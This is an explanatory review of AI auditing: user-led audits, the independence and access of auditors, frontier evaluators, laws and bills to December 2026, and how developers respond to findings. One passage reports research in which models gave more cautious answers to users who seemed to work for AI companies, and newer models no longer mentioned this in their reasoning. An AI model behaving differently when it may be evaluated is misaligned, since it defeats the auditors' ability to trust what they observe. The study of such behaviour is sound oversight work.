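In June 2024, Colorado passed a law that requires companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Two of the union's organisers told the researchers that the data had helped them negotiate the bill. Calacci and colleagues can't trace any particular wording in the law to their data, and they acknowledge that the organisers may not have wanted to criticise partners they hoped to keep working with. Individual trips with take rates of 80% or more were especially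 useful to organisers, but the overall average conflicted with some of what their members believed.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, studied whether people got what they wanted from ChatGPT. They gave 26 students at an American university a browser extension for reporting on their conversations. Each report included the transcript, a rating from 1 to 5, and the student's account of what they were trying to do and how it went. In two weeks, the students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable.

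The average rating was 4.19, but in 23% of the conversations the student's notes or rating showed that they had not achieved their goal. One student rated a long conversation 4 and called it helpful, but noted that about a tenth of it was inaccurate. A developer who saw only the ratings would have counted that conversation as a success, much as OpenAI took users' approval of the GPT-4o update as a good sign.

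ChatGPT failed in 30% of the reported conversations with follow-up questions and 12% of those with a single question. Students had more reason to keep asking when the first answer was poor, so the extra questions probably didn't cause the failures. A developer could still use long conversations as a warning sign. Because the students chose which conversations to report, the overall failure rate of 23% can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails.

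Teachers in Hawai'i use chatbots to plan lessons, and state policy requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, who discussed cultural errors they had seen and designed tools for catching them. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT answered a question about Captain Cook by saying that Hawaiians had welcomed him, that tensions grew and that he died in Hawai'i in 1779. The answer left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

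Every statement in that answer could be true, so a test that checks only for false statements would pass it. The educators wanted tools that show where an answer comes from and whether it reflects a Western or a Native Hawaiian point of view. Many AI products already cite sources, but the educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy, or how the knowledge had been passed down, because this is central to Hawaiian practice. The study produced designs, and the next step would be to build one and test what problems it detects.

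### Prototypes and imagined systems

Two other studies did not use a deployed product. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, built a search engine for English Wikipedia and invited 21 people to audit it in three workshops. The participants compared two ways of ranking the results. One matches pages to the words in the query, and the other uses a neural network to match pages to the query's meaning. For "famous doctor", the neural ranker did better, scoring 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the word-matching ranker scored 0.09.

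Such measures leave out concerns the participants raised, including how results represent social groups and how they affect public knowledge. The participants also wanted to see which pages the engine could search and to have a way to challenge the results.

The researchers had also manipulated one of the rankings to plant a flaw. The participants had come to trust the neural ranker, so they examined its results less critically and missed the manipulation. Experience with a system can therefore make people worse at auditing it, at least when it usually works well. An organiser could warn participants at the start that some results may be manipulated, though this would make the session less like ordinary use.

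In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop for 16 queer people at an AI conference. The exercise didn't require a working system. Four groups each received a description of a type of system or the work behind it: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot paid for by targeted advertising, a filter for sexual images, and the labelling of hateful content by low-paid workers. For each stage of development, the groups listed possible harms under four headings: what the system produces, what behaviour it encourages, whom it connects or separates, and what terms it imposes.

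The group that examined the therapy chatbot worried that in some transcripts of past therapy, the therapist would have treated being queer as an illness. But they also saw a reason to offer the chatbot, since some young people can't safely see a therapist. All four groups traced harms to how the developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all used the same worksheet, which asked about those stages.

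Pranav and colleagues say that they did not compare their workshop with a conventional audit, so they can't show that the workshop found harms a technical audit would miss. The participants also worked in AI or AI policy, which makes them unusual users.

### Tools for insiders and outsiders

Katell and colleagues contrast their toolkit with the AI Blindspot cards, which are for the people who build or deploy a system. A tool's audience affects almost everything else about it, as the table shows.

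| Tool | Access | Skill needed | Who sets the question | What comes out | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Blindspot cards | The team's own plans and system | Knowledge of the project | The team, prompted by the cards | A discussion | Nobody outside the team |
| Canada's impact assessment | The department's own records | Knowledge of the system and its legal setting | The Treasury Board | An impact level and published answers | The department |
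| Algorithmic Equity Toolkit | Public documents and officials' answers | No technical skill | Residents | Questions on the public record | In Seattle, the council weighs public comments |
| IndieLabel | The system's outputs and individual annotators' ratings | No technical skill | The user | A report with likely errors | Nobody |
| WeAudit | The system's outputs | No technical skill | The user | A report for practitioners | Nobody |
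| FairFare | Drivers' own pay records | Researchers to run the analysis | The union, with the researchers | Statistics for negotiations | Nobody |

The insiders' tools provide good access to the system, but affected people don't decide what to test. Users have more say with the other tools, but they usually have no right to a reply from the company. FairFare got further than most because the union was already campaigning for a bill and had its members' trust. IndieLabel and WeAudit are easier to use on a new topic, but their users have to persuade a company that has no obligation to them.

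Some studies called participatory do not meet the definition of an end-user audit. The organisers chose the scenarios in Pranav and colleagues' workshop, and the researchers chose the search engine and the manipulation in the Glasgow study. Participants in both could judge what they saw but had little say in what to examine.

### Small groups, hard work and little power

These groups are small and unrepresentative, so they can't show how common a harm is. But only one member has to recognise a harm for the group to report it. If one in ten people in a community would recognise a certain harm, a random group of 16 has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred would, the chance is 15%. People from a single conference or campus have more in common than a random group, so they are likely to miss more.

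Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that relying on a few representatives can hide disagreements within a community and that its dominant members may end up defining harm for everyone. IndieLabel partly avoids this by keeping each user's ratings separate so that a developer can see the disagreements, but the developer still has to decide whose view the filter should follow.

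The practitioners in the 2022 industry study had trouble recruiting and rewarding users, and also trouble getting actionable findings from them. In MonitrLLM, for example, the researchers could tell in 11 of the 45 failed conversations that the student was dissatisfied, but not what had gone wrong. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that advice about a type of system is similarly hard for the makers of a particular product to apply.

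FairFare suggests that it helps to narrow the question early. The union started with a general concern about unfairness. It decided against studying bonus offers, which disappear from a driver's screen within 30 seconds, and chose a quantity that anyone could calculate from two prices. Better reporting tools such as WeAudit should also help, but only if the company assigns someone to read the reports.

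Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that works on algorithmic audits, objects that end-user audits shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, which introduces IndieLabel to the public, AVID accepts that users often lack the skills, time and resources, and offers the tool as a remedy. Cha worries that marginalised users would do most of the auditing work and give up the most privacy, while others benefit.

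Some organisers pay participants. Rezk and colleagues gave each participant £40 in cash, while the MonitrLLM students were only entered in a draw for six $50 gift cards. Good tools can also reduce the work. Before FairFare, organisers collected screenshots from drivers by hand. Neither payment nor better tools remove the risk to privacy. FairFare stores names separately from trips, but a court could still order the researchers or the payroll service to reveal who took part, and organisers said that some drivers were too wary to sign up.

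The most serious objection is that people can be consulted without having any power. Amsterdam's council got the city to change the model, but it could not stop the pilot. Cha notes that designers often consult a community once, while planning a system, and don't return after people start using it. Calacci and colleagues are also cautious about what data can achieve. Colorado's law requires companies to disclose prices and pay, but it doesn't limit the take rate, and its final text was a compromise the companies helped negotiate.

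The cases in which users got results suggest that a good finding also needs support, such as public pressure, a union or a vote. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is built around this idea, directing residents' questions to elected representatives who can refuse to approve a system.

### Moving these audits before deployment

Most of the systems in these studies were already in use, including Uber's pricing, ChatGPT, the chatbots in Hawaiian schools and Perspective API. There are several ways to involve users earlier.

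If a law like Seattle's applies when a public agency buys a system, residents can question officials while the council is still free to say no. In practice, many of Seattle's reviews covered technologies the city was already using, which are harder to give up.

For private products, developers could hold workshops with a prototype. Paying all 21 participants in the search study cost £840 in total, which is little compared with the cost of developing most products. Before a prototype exists, developers could use written scenarios, as Pranav and colleagues did, but describe the planned product instead of a general type of product. That would make the findings easier to act on, and developers could still change the goal or the data.

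Developers could also use IndieLabel before release. Users rate comments rather than a particular filter, so a developer could collect the ratings once and compare them with the scores from each new version. Because language changes, the developer would need to add new comments and invite new people from time to time. Otherwise, the filter could do well on old insults but miss current ones.

All of these options require access to the system, which outsiders seldom have before release. IndieLabel also requires the individual annotators' ratings, which a developer may keep private. If the developer invites the users, it can choose agreeable ones, limit what they examine and ignore what they find. A prior agreement could let a community group choose the participants and publish its findings, and give the developer a deadline for replying. Developers have little reason to accept such terms unless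 a customer or a law requires it.

Some harms can't be found early, even with full access, because they emerge long after a workshop with a prototype would have ended. Cha points out that a chatbot that adapts to each user may behave differently after months of conversation, and that the user's sense of what is harmful may change in that time.

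## Interviews, surveys and laws on who audits

Professional AI auditors also report little power over the organisations they examine. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and held ten interviews with leading figures in the field. Four-fifths of the auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the organisation to deal with problems by a set date, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before deployment.

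The four-fifths figure doesn't show how often organisations ignore their auditors, because an auditor who made fifty recommendations and had one rejected counts the same as one who had all fifty rejected.

The auditors ranked cost and getting organisations to agree to an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed legal advice for the reluctance. If a company investigates its model and finds discrimination, it has to fix the problem and can no longer claim ignorance, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. Some blind spots may therefore remain, however good the search methods become.

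Access depended on the auditor's tie to the company. No internal auditor lacked data or technical access, but 58% of hired outside auditors and 50% of independent ones did. The last two percentages come from very small groups, since only 16 respondents had worked as hired outside auditors and 11 as independent ones.

Few auditors let others check their work. Of 43 auditors asked in one survey for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation, four supplied results, and several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Only 7% of respondents used a standardised framework and set of tools. About 78% tested accuracy or fairness on data, but only about half checked whether people harmed by a system could report the harm or appeal. Most respondents were American. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so auditors of today's language models may work differently.

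### Which stages lack tools

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. They also catalogued 390 audit tools, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software. The table shows roughly how many tools they found for each stage of an audit. Some tools count towards more than one stage.

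| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which systems and harms to investigate | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting data or model access from the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data without the company | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Measuring performance | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS charts |
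| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The shortage of tools at the first stage matters most for blind spots. The count of 43 understates this shortage because many of the tools are databases of past harms, which can't reveal a new fault in an unreleased system. Few, among them the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, were made for working with affected people. The catalogue ends in September 2023, so it leaves out Petri and the other investigator agents that now help with this stage.

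Having so many standards tools helps less than it seems to, because about 75 are statements of principle and only 8% of the tools for this stage include any code or data. Practitioners still complained that they didn't know which standard to apply. They also wanted help with cleaning data, but Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for that. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and what they could be used to measure.

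Outsiders who collect their own data also risk retaliation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data donated by users to study its advertising. The company suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but backtracked after the commission called the claim inaccurate. Even so, one journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that working from outside could reveal more than having inside access. Cen and Alur make a similar argument for black-box audits.

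More recent research suggests the profession is still unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems as a whole, including how their parts fit together. Over 66% of the audits it covers were concepts or proposals. The audits involved more than ten kinds of auditor, and their criteria varied widely. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete a specific course in quality management before they can certify anyone.

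### Who gets results

Birhane and colleagues compared the effects of audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments. Journalists had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a US Department of Justice settlement that made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also had clear successes. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities, and Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, got the Home Office to stop using a visa algorithm.

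Academic audits rarely came with specific demands, and their effects were often unclear at the time of publication. The effects of consultancies' audits were also mostly unclear, partly because the work is confidential. Journalists' audits probably look more effective in this comparison than they are, since Birhane and colleagues looked at two outlets known for their investigations and did not count the stories that changed nothing.

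Like most outside audits, these audits usually came after a system had harmed people. But Birhane and colleagues think an audit's timing matters less than whether it names a specific target and makes specific demands. So developers could ask auditors, before release, to say exactly what should change.

### Who examines the most advanced models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two stages of assessment in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The developer's own teams first assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may then confirm the results or contribute expertise "where appropriate". The internal teams have the best access, but the developer pays them and sets the release date they work towards.

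Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need the developer's money, but they still need access to the model. Some also depend on other institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any models.

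Kenya may have been able to run the tests, but an institute that never runs them will find it hard to repeat one when a new model comes out, or to check a result it doubts. Adan and colleagues therefore include in independence the means to repeat a test, funding that continues over several years, and freedom to choose methods and publish findings.

Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, depend more directly on the developers' cooperation. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe two usual arrangements, in which a developer either gives evaluators access voluntarily or pays them to do the work. In both cases the developer largely controls what they test and what they can publish. Evaluators have also complained of very short deadlines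 and missing information about the models. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in better terms, but their account agrees with the earlier survey.

Donations let some evaluators avoid taking developers' money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and too small for the work needed. An evaluator without steady funding can't easily keep staff ready for a model that may arrive with little notice.

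### Auditors with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, including to unreleased models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not a finding for being unfavourable.

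Having auditors work alongside a company's employees would greatly improve access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who work and socialise with employees may become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected commercial and political disputes over what to remove from reports. These may have begun already, as Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over the publication of findings.

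Embedded auditors may also see different behaviour from the model. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones did not. Embedded auditors should therefore run some tests posing as ordinary users, much as deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations.

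Evaluators will also need enough staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that part of the work. Few non-profits could afford a team like that to audit a large developer. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on a new evaluation practice, which may help with staffing but brings in a firm with its own commercial interests. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warned that traditional auditing firms and investors would shape what counts as an audit.

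### When the audited company pays and chooses

A company that chooses its auditor can avoid a strict one, and an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues point out that being chosen, paid or employed by the audited organisation has compromised auditors in other fields.

HireVue, which makes hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments and decided the scope. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and it made people accept a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Another hiring software company, pymetrics, paid academics to examine its software and marketed the result as a "third-party audit", although several of its employees were co-authors. These cases show how a company can use an audit it controls as advertising, though they don't show that either audit was wrong.

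Supporters of outside audits often compare them to financial auditing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on their clients' accounts, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But the risk of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts, so the example is less reassuring than the group intends.

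AI audits are less trustworthy than financial audits, even though companies pay for both. Financial auditors work to common standards under laws passed after earlier scandals. AI auditors have no generally accepted standard for a rigorous audit, so it is hard to prove that a lenient one did poor work.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They would also require people who move between a developer and an auditing firm to wait before starting the new job. Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make an auditor's income less dependent on any one client. But the forum belongs to the developers, so someone else would have to choose the auditors.

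### The case for and against licences

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight. They imagine an insurer whose AI charges too much in some neighbourhoods. An auditor with access to the insurer's systems traces the fault to old accident data, proposes a fix and checks in later audits that the insurer has made it. Licensing could help ensure that auditors know how to do this, and the threat of losing a licence would discourage them from favouring clients.

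In a survey of auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, but accrediting auditors was among their lowest priorities. Accreditation could become a rubber stamp, exclude the journalists and community groups who have exposed some of the worst faults, or fix narrow methods in place. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that laws would define audits too narrowly, while others feared that a loose definition would let companies get away with cursory checks.

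For now, a public register with rules on financial ties is easier to justify than a licence based on technical skill, because there are no settled auditing methods on which to examine applicants. Any licence should apply only to people who do legally required audits, so that independent investigators can work without one.

### The rules as of December 2026

The table shows the main rules on who must audit AI systems and when.

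| Rule | Is an outside auditor required? | Start | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, but the accord is voluntary | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 | No audit is tied to a release |
| California SB 53 | No | In force | Developers publish information about risks |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they regulate the auditors | 2028 and 2029 | No |
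| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | Reports are due before release, but audits are annual |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division, xAI, signed an accord on the most advanced models. Under the accord, each company should set up controls on its models and an internal team to check them, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An independent outside auditor should then assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes any problems.

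The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review.

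The accord creates no legal duties, so nobody can enforce these promises, though Trump described it as morally binding. It also sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before the first report. The auditor's task is to check the company's controls, and this may not include searching each new model for faults that the controls weren't designed to catch.

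### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), developers design their own ways of managing risk and publish evidence about them, while government bodies have powers to check the developers' claims. This approach suits a field where developers hold most of the expertise, but the government can only check claims if it has skilled staff or outside evaluators. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

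Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of how they handle catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. A developer could still release a new model soon after one audit and not face another for months, though it would have to publish a transparency report first.

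California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide which groups qualify as independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Developers do not have to use one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Its effect on academics and journalists will depend on how the state defines an audit.

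Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In a 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents considered these organisations most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse. They rated outside verification combined with other safeguards at least as highly as verification alone.

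Most of these laws and proposals focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Kalkar and colleagues object that the need for an outside audit depends on the use, since the same model may need one to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. An annual audit of catastrophic risks would probably miss a fault like the one in Amsterdam's welfare model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed rules could protect companies more than people, and gives New York City's narrow law on hiring software as an example.

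### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a general check before release. A company that makes a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into use. The assessment covers whether the company's risk management, data, documentation and testing meet the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company can do the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

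Companies don't have to do this yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, a company's self-assessment may miss whatever its own team has overlooked. For the most capable general-purpose models, an EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define exactly what that means.

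### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger requirements, but none is law. Under a discussion draft from June 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license organisations to assess advanced models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have required large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed organisation every six months.

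Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would not pay these evaluators, but working inside the companies could expose them to the social pressures that Chiodo described. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

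## Public records of what was reported and what was done

A law can require an audit without ensuring that anyone fixes the problems the auditors find. To check whether a developer acted, outsiders need to know what the auditors found, in which version of the system, and what the developer did next. Developers and auditors usually spread this information over several documents and often leave out what the developer did.

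### Model cards, system cards and audit reports

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short summaries that would include separate results for different groups. A card for a car's sign detector could give its miss rate in snow, but only if the developer had thought to measure it.

System cards have become longer and cover more safety tests, but developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Developers also funded some of the outside evaluators who helped test their models.

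Outsiders rarely repeat a developer's test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Both a developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs. For these, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the test, and the developers gave none. The developers may have kept those details in their own files, where readers can't use them to check the results.

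Auditors write their own reports, but the developer may control whether they are published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw from an assessment and block the publication of bad findings. Such clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but readers then can't tell whether a company would have suppressed a good result if it had been bad.

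For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. The published version omits some supporting context and doesn't mark every omission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and a guarantee that developers can't block findings. METR also labels its evaluations by the developer's role. In its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is labeled "Partnership", and a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is labeled "No company involvement".

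Some audit findings contain trade secrets or would help attackers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of the audit's scope, overall result and limitations. A business that uses another company's model would learn how the model performs in its own setting, without seeing the developer's secrets. This compromise is reasonable, but an overall result is too vague for the public to check whether the company fixed a particular fault.

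### Reporting how an audit was done

Readers also need to know how much an audit could have found. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for this. Auditors would justify their choices, state their assumptions, admit the limits of their work and report the six kinds of information in the table. To see how much of this information auditors already disclose, the researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced models, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

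| Topic | What the auditors should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The test procedure and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Their access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid them | 0.15 |
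| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on access and integrity, the details readers need most when a report finds no problem. An auditor with two days and black-box access could easily have missed a fault that another auditor would find in a month. Only seven of the 20 reports mentioned access or resources, and none covered them comprehensively. No report gave explicit conditions under which its findings would expire.

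Rules and company policies do little to correct this. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on the integrity of the process and two for reporting on access and resources.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Auditors would get full marks for review if they disclosed that nobody had reviewed their report and explained why. Audit cards also take time to write, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that auditors often have little time. But auditors already know what access they had and who paid them, so they could fill in those two fields, which are the most neglected, in a few minutes unless a contract forbids it.

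### What a usable finding contains

A finding must be precise for the developer to act on it and for outsiders to check the repair. Here is an example of a record for an invented finding about a sign detector.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Detector 4.2, with the software that will run in the car |
| Access | Black-box, plus a list of the countries where the training photographs come from |
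| Method | 200 daylight photographs, each of a different stop sign with a quarter to a half of its face under snow |
| Result | The detector missed 50 signs, or 25% (95% interval: 19% to 32%) |
| Owner | The head of the detection team |
| Deadline | 31 January 2027, and before any sale in a country with regular snow |
| Retest | 299 photographs of other snowy signs, with no misses allowed |
| Response | The owner fills this in and gives reasons |

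Without the version number, the company could reply that the fault affected only an older detector, and nobody could check. Without an owner and a deadline, each team can assume that another will deal with the problem. The retest uses new photographs because engineers may have trained the detector on the first 200. If the detector missed no signs in the retest, this would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. However, a detector that misses only 0.5% of such signs would still fail about 78% of the time. The auditor could make such failures less likely by using a larger set and allowing a few misses.

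The company might fix the detector by training it on snowy photographs, restrict its use to warm countries, or delay the release. It could also disclose the fault and sell the detector anyway, or abandon it, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Disclosure is usually the cheapest choice, but a warning in the driver's manual does little to protect a pedestrian at a snowy junction. The company might combine responses, for example by selling the car only in Spain until the detector passes the retest. If the company thinks the finding is wrong, the record should include its reasons so that the auditor can answer them.

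### How often developers publicly respond

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports on the most advanced models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings, which they then narrowed down.

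| Group | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies therefore can't easily dismiss these hazards as irrelevant. But the frameworks concentrate on severe risks, so the rule probably leaves out many ordinary blind spots, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to one group of users.

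To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. By this standard, 86.0% of the significant findings had no adequate response.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that drew no public response. If a company blocked a jailbreak that a government institute had reported, but its next system card mentioned only "improved safeguards", the study would count that as no response because the company did not say which finding it had acted on. Companies also have reasons not to disclose repairs, since the details can help attackers and an admission of fault can help someone suing them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 faults they quietly fixed, but if they fixed half, the true response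 rate would be 57% instead of 14%.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies deal with AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do because it relies on public documents. It also warns against overestimating what they do, because a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily reduced it. Some of the 25 documented responses may likewise have failed to solve the problem.

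The 86% figure is better evidence about accountability than about safety, because it shows that the public usually can't find out what a company did about a serious finding. Companies could change that with little effort by publishing a short reply to each finding, even if they left out the technical details.

The Belfer Center study found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The White House accord includes some of these procedures, but only as voluntary commitments.

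### Three companies that changed after an audit

Outsiders who can retest a system don't have to rely on what the company discloses. *Gender Shades* publicly named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ for their errors in guessing people's gender from photographs, and all three companies released updates within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits of members of parliament, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos.

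The table shows the share of faces each program got wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

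In 2018, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before the first audit. This suggests that the three companies named in the audit improved because of it, and that their rivals did not learn much from it.

The comparison can't prove that the audit caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, and the comparison group had only two companies. Face analysis was improving generally at the time, and the named companies may have been planning updates anyway. However, all three improved greatly in a short time on the demographic group the audit had singled out, and coincidence is unlikely to explain all three cases.

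The companies also knew what the test involved. A company could have improved its results on formal portraits of politicians without doing as well on poorly lit photographs of other people. Retesting with new faces would have addressed this, for the same reason the sign detector's retest needs new photographs. Even after its update, IBM's program misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

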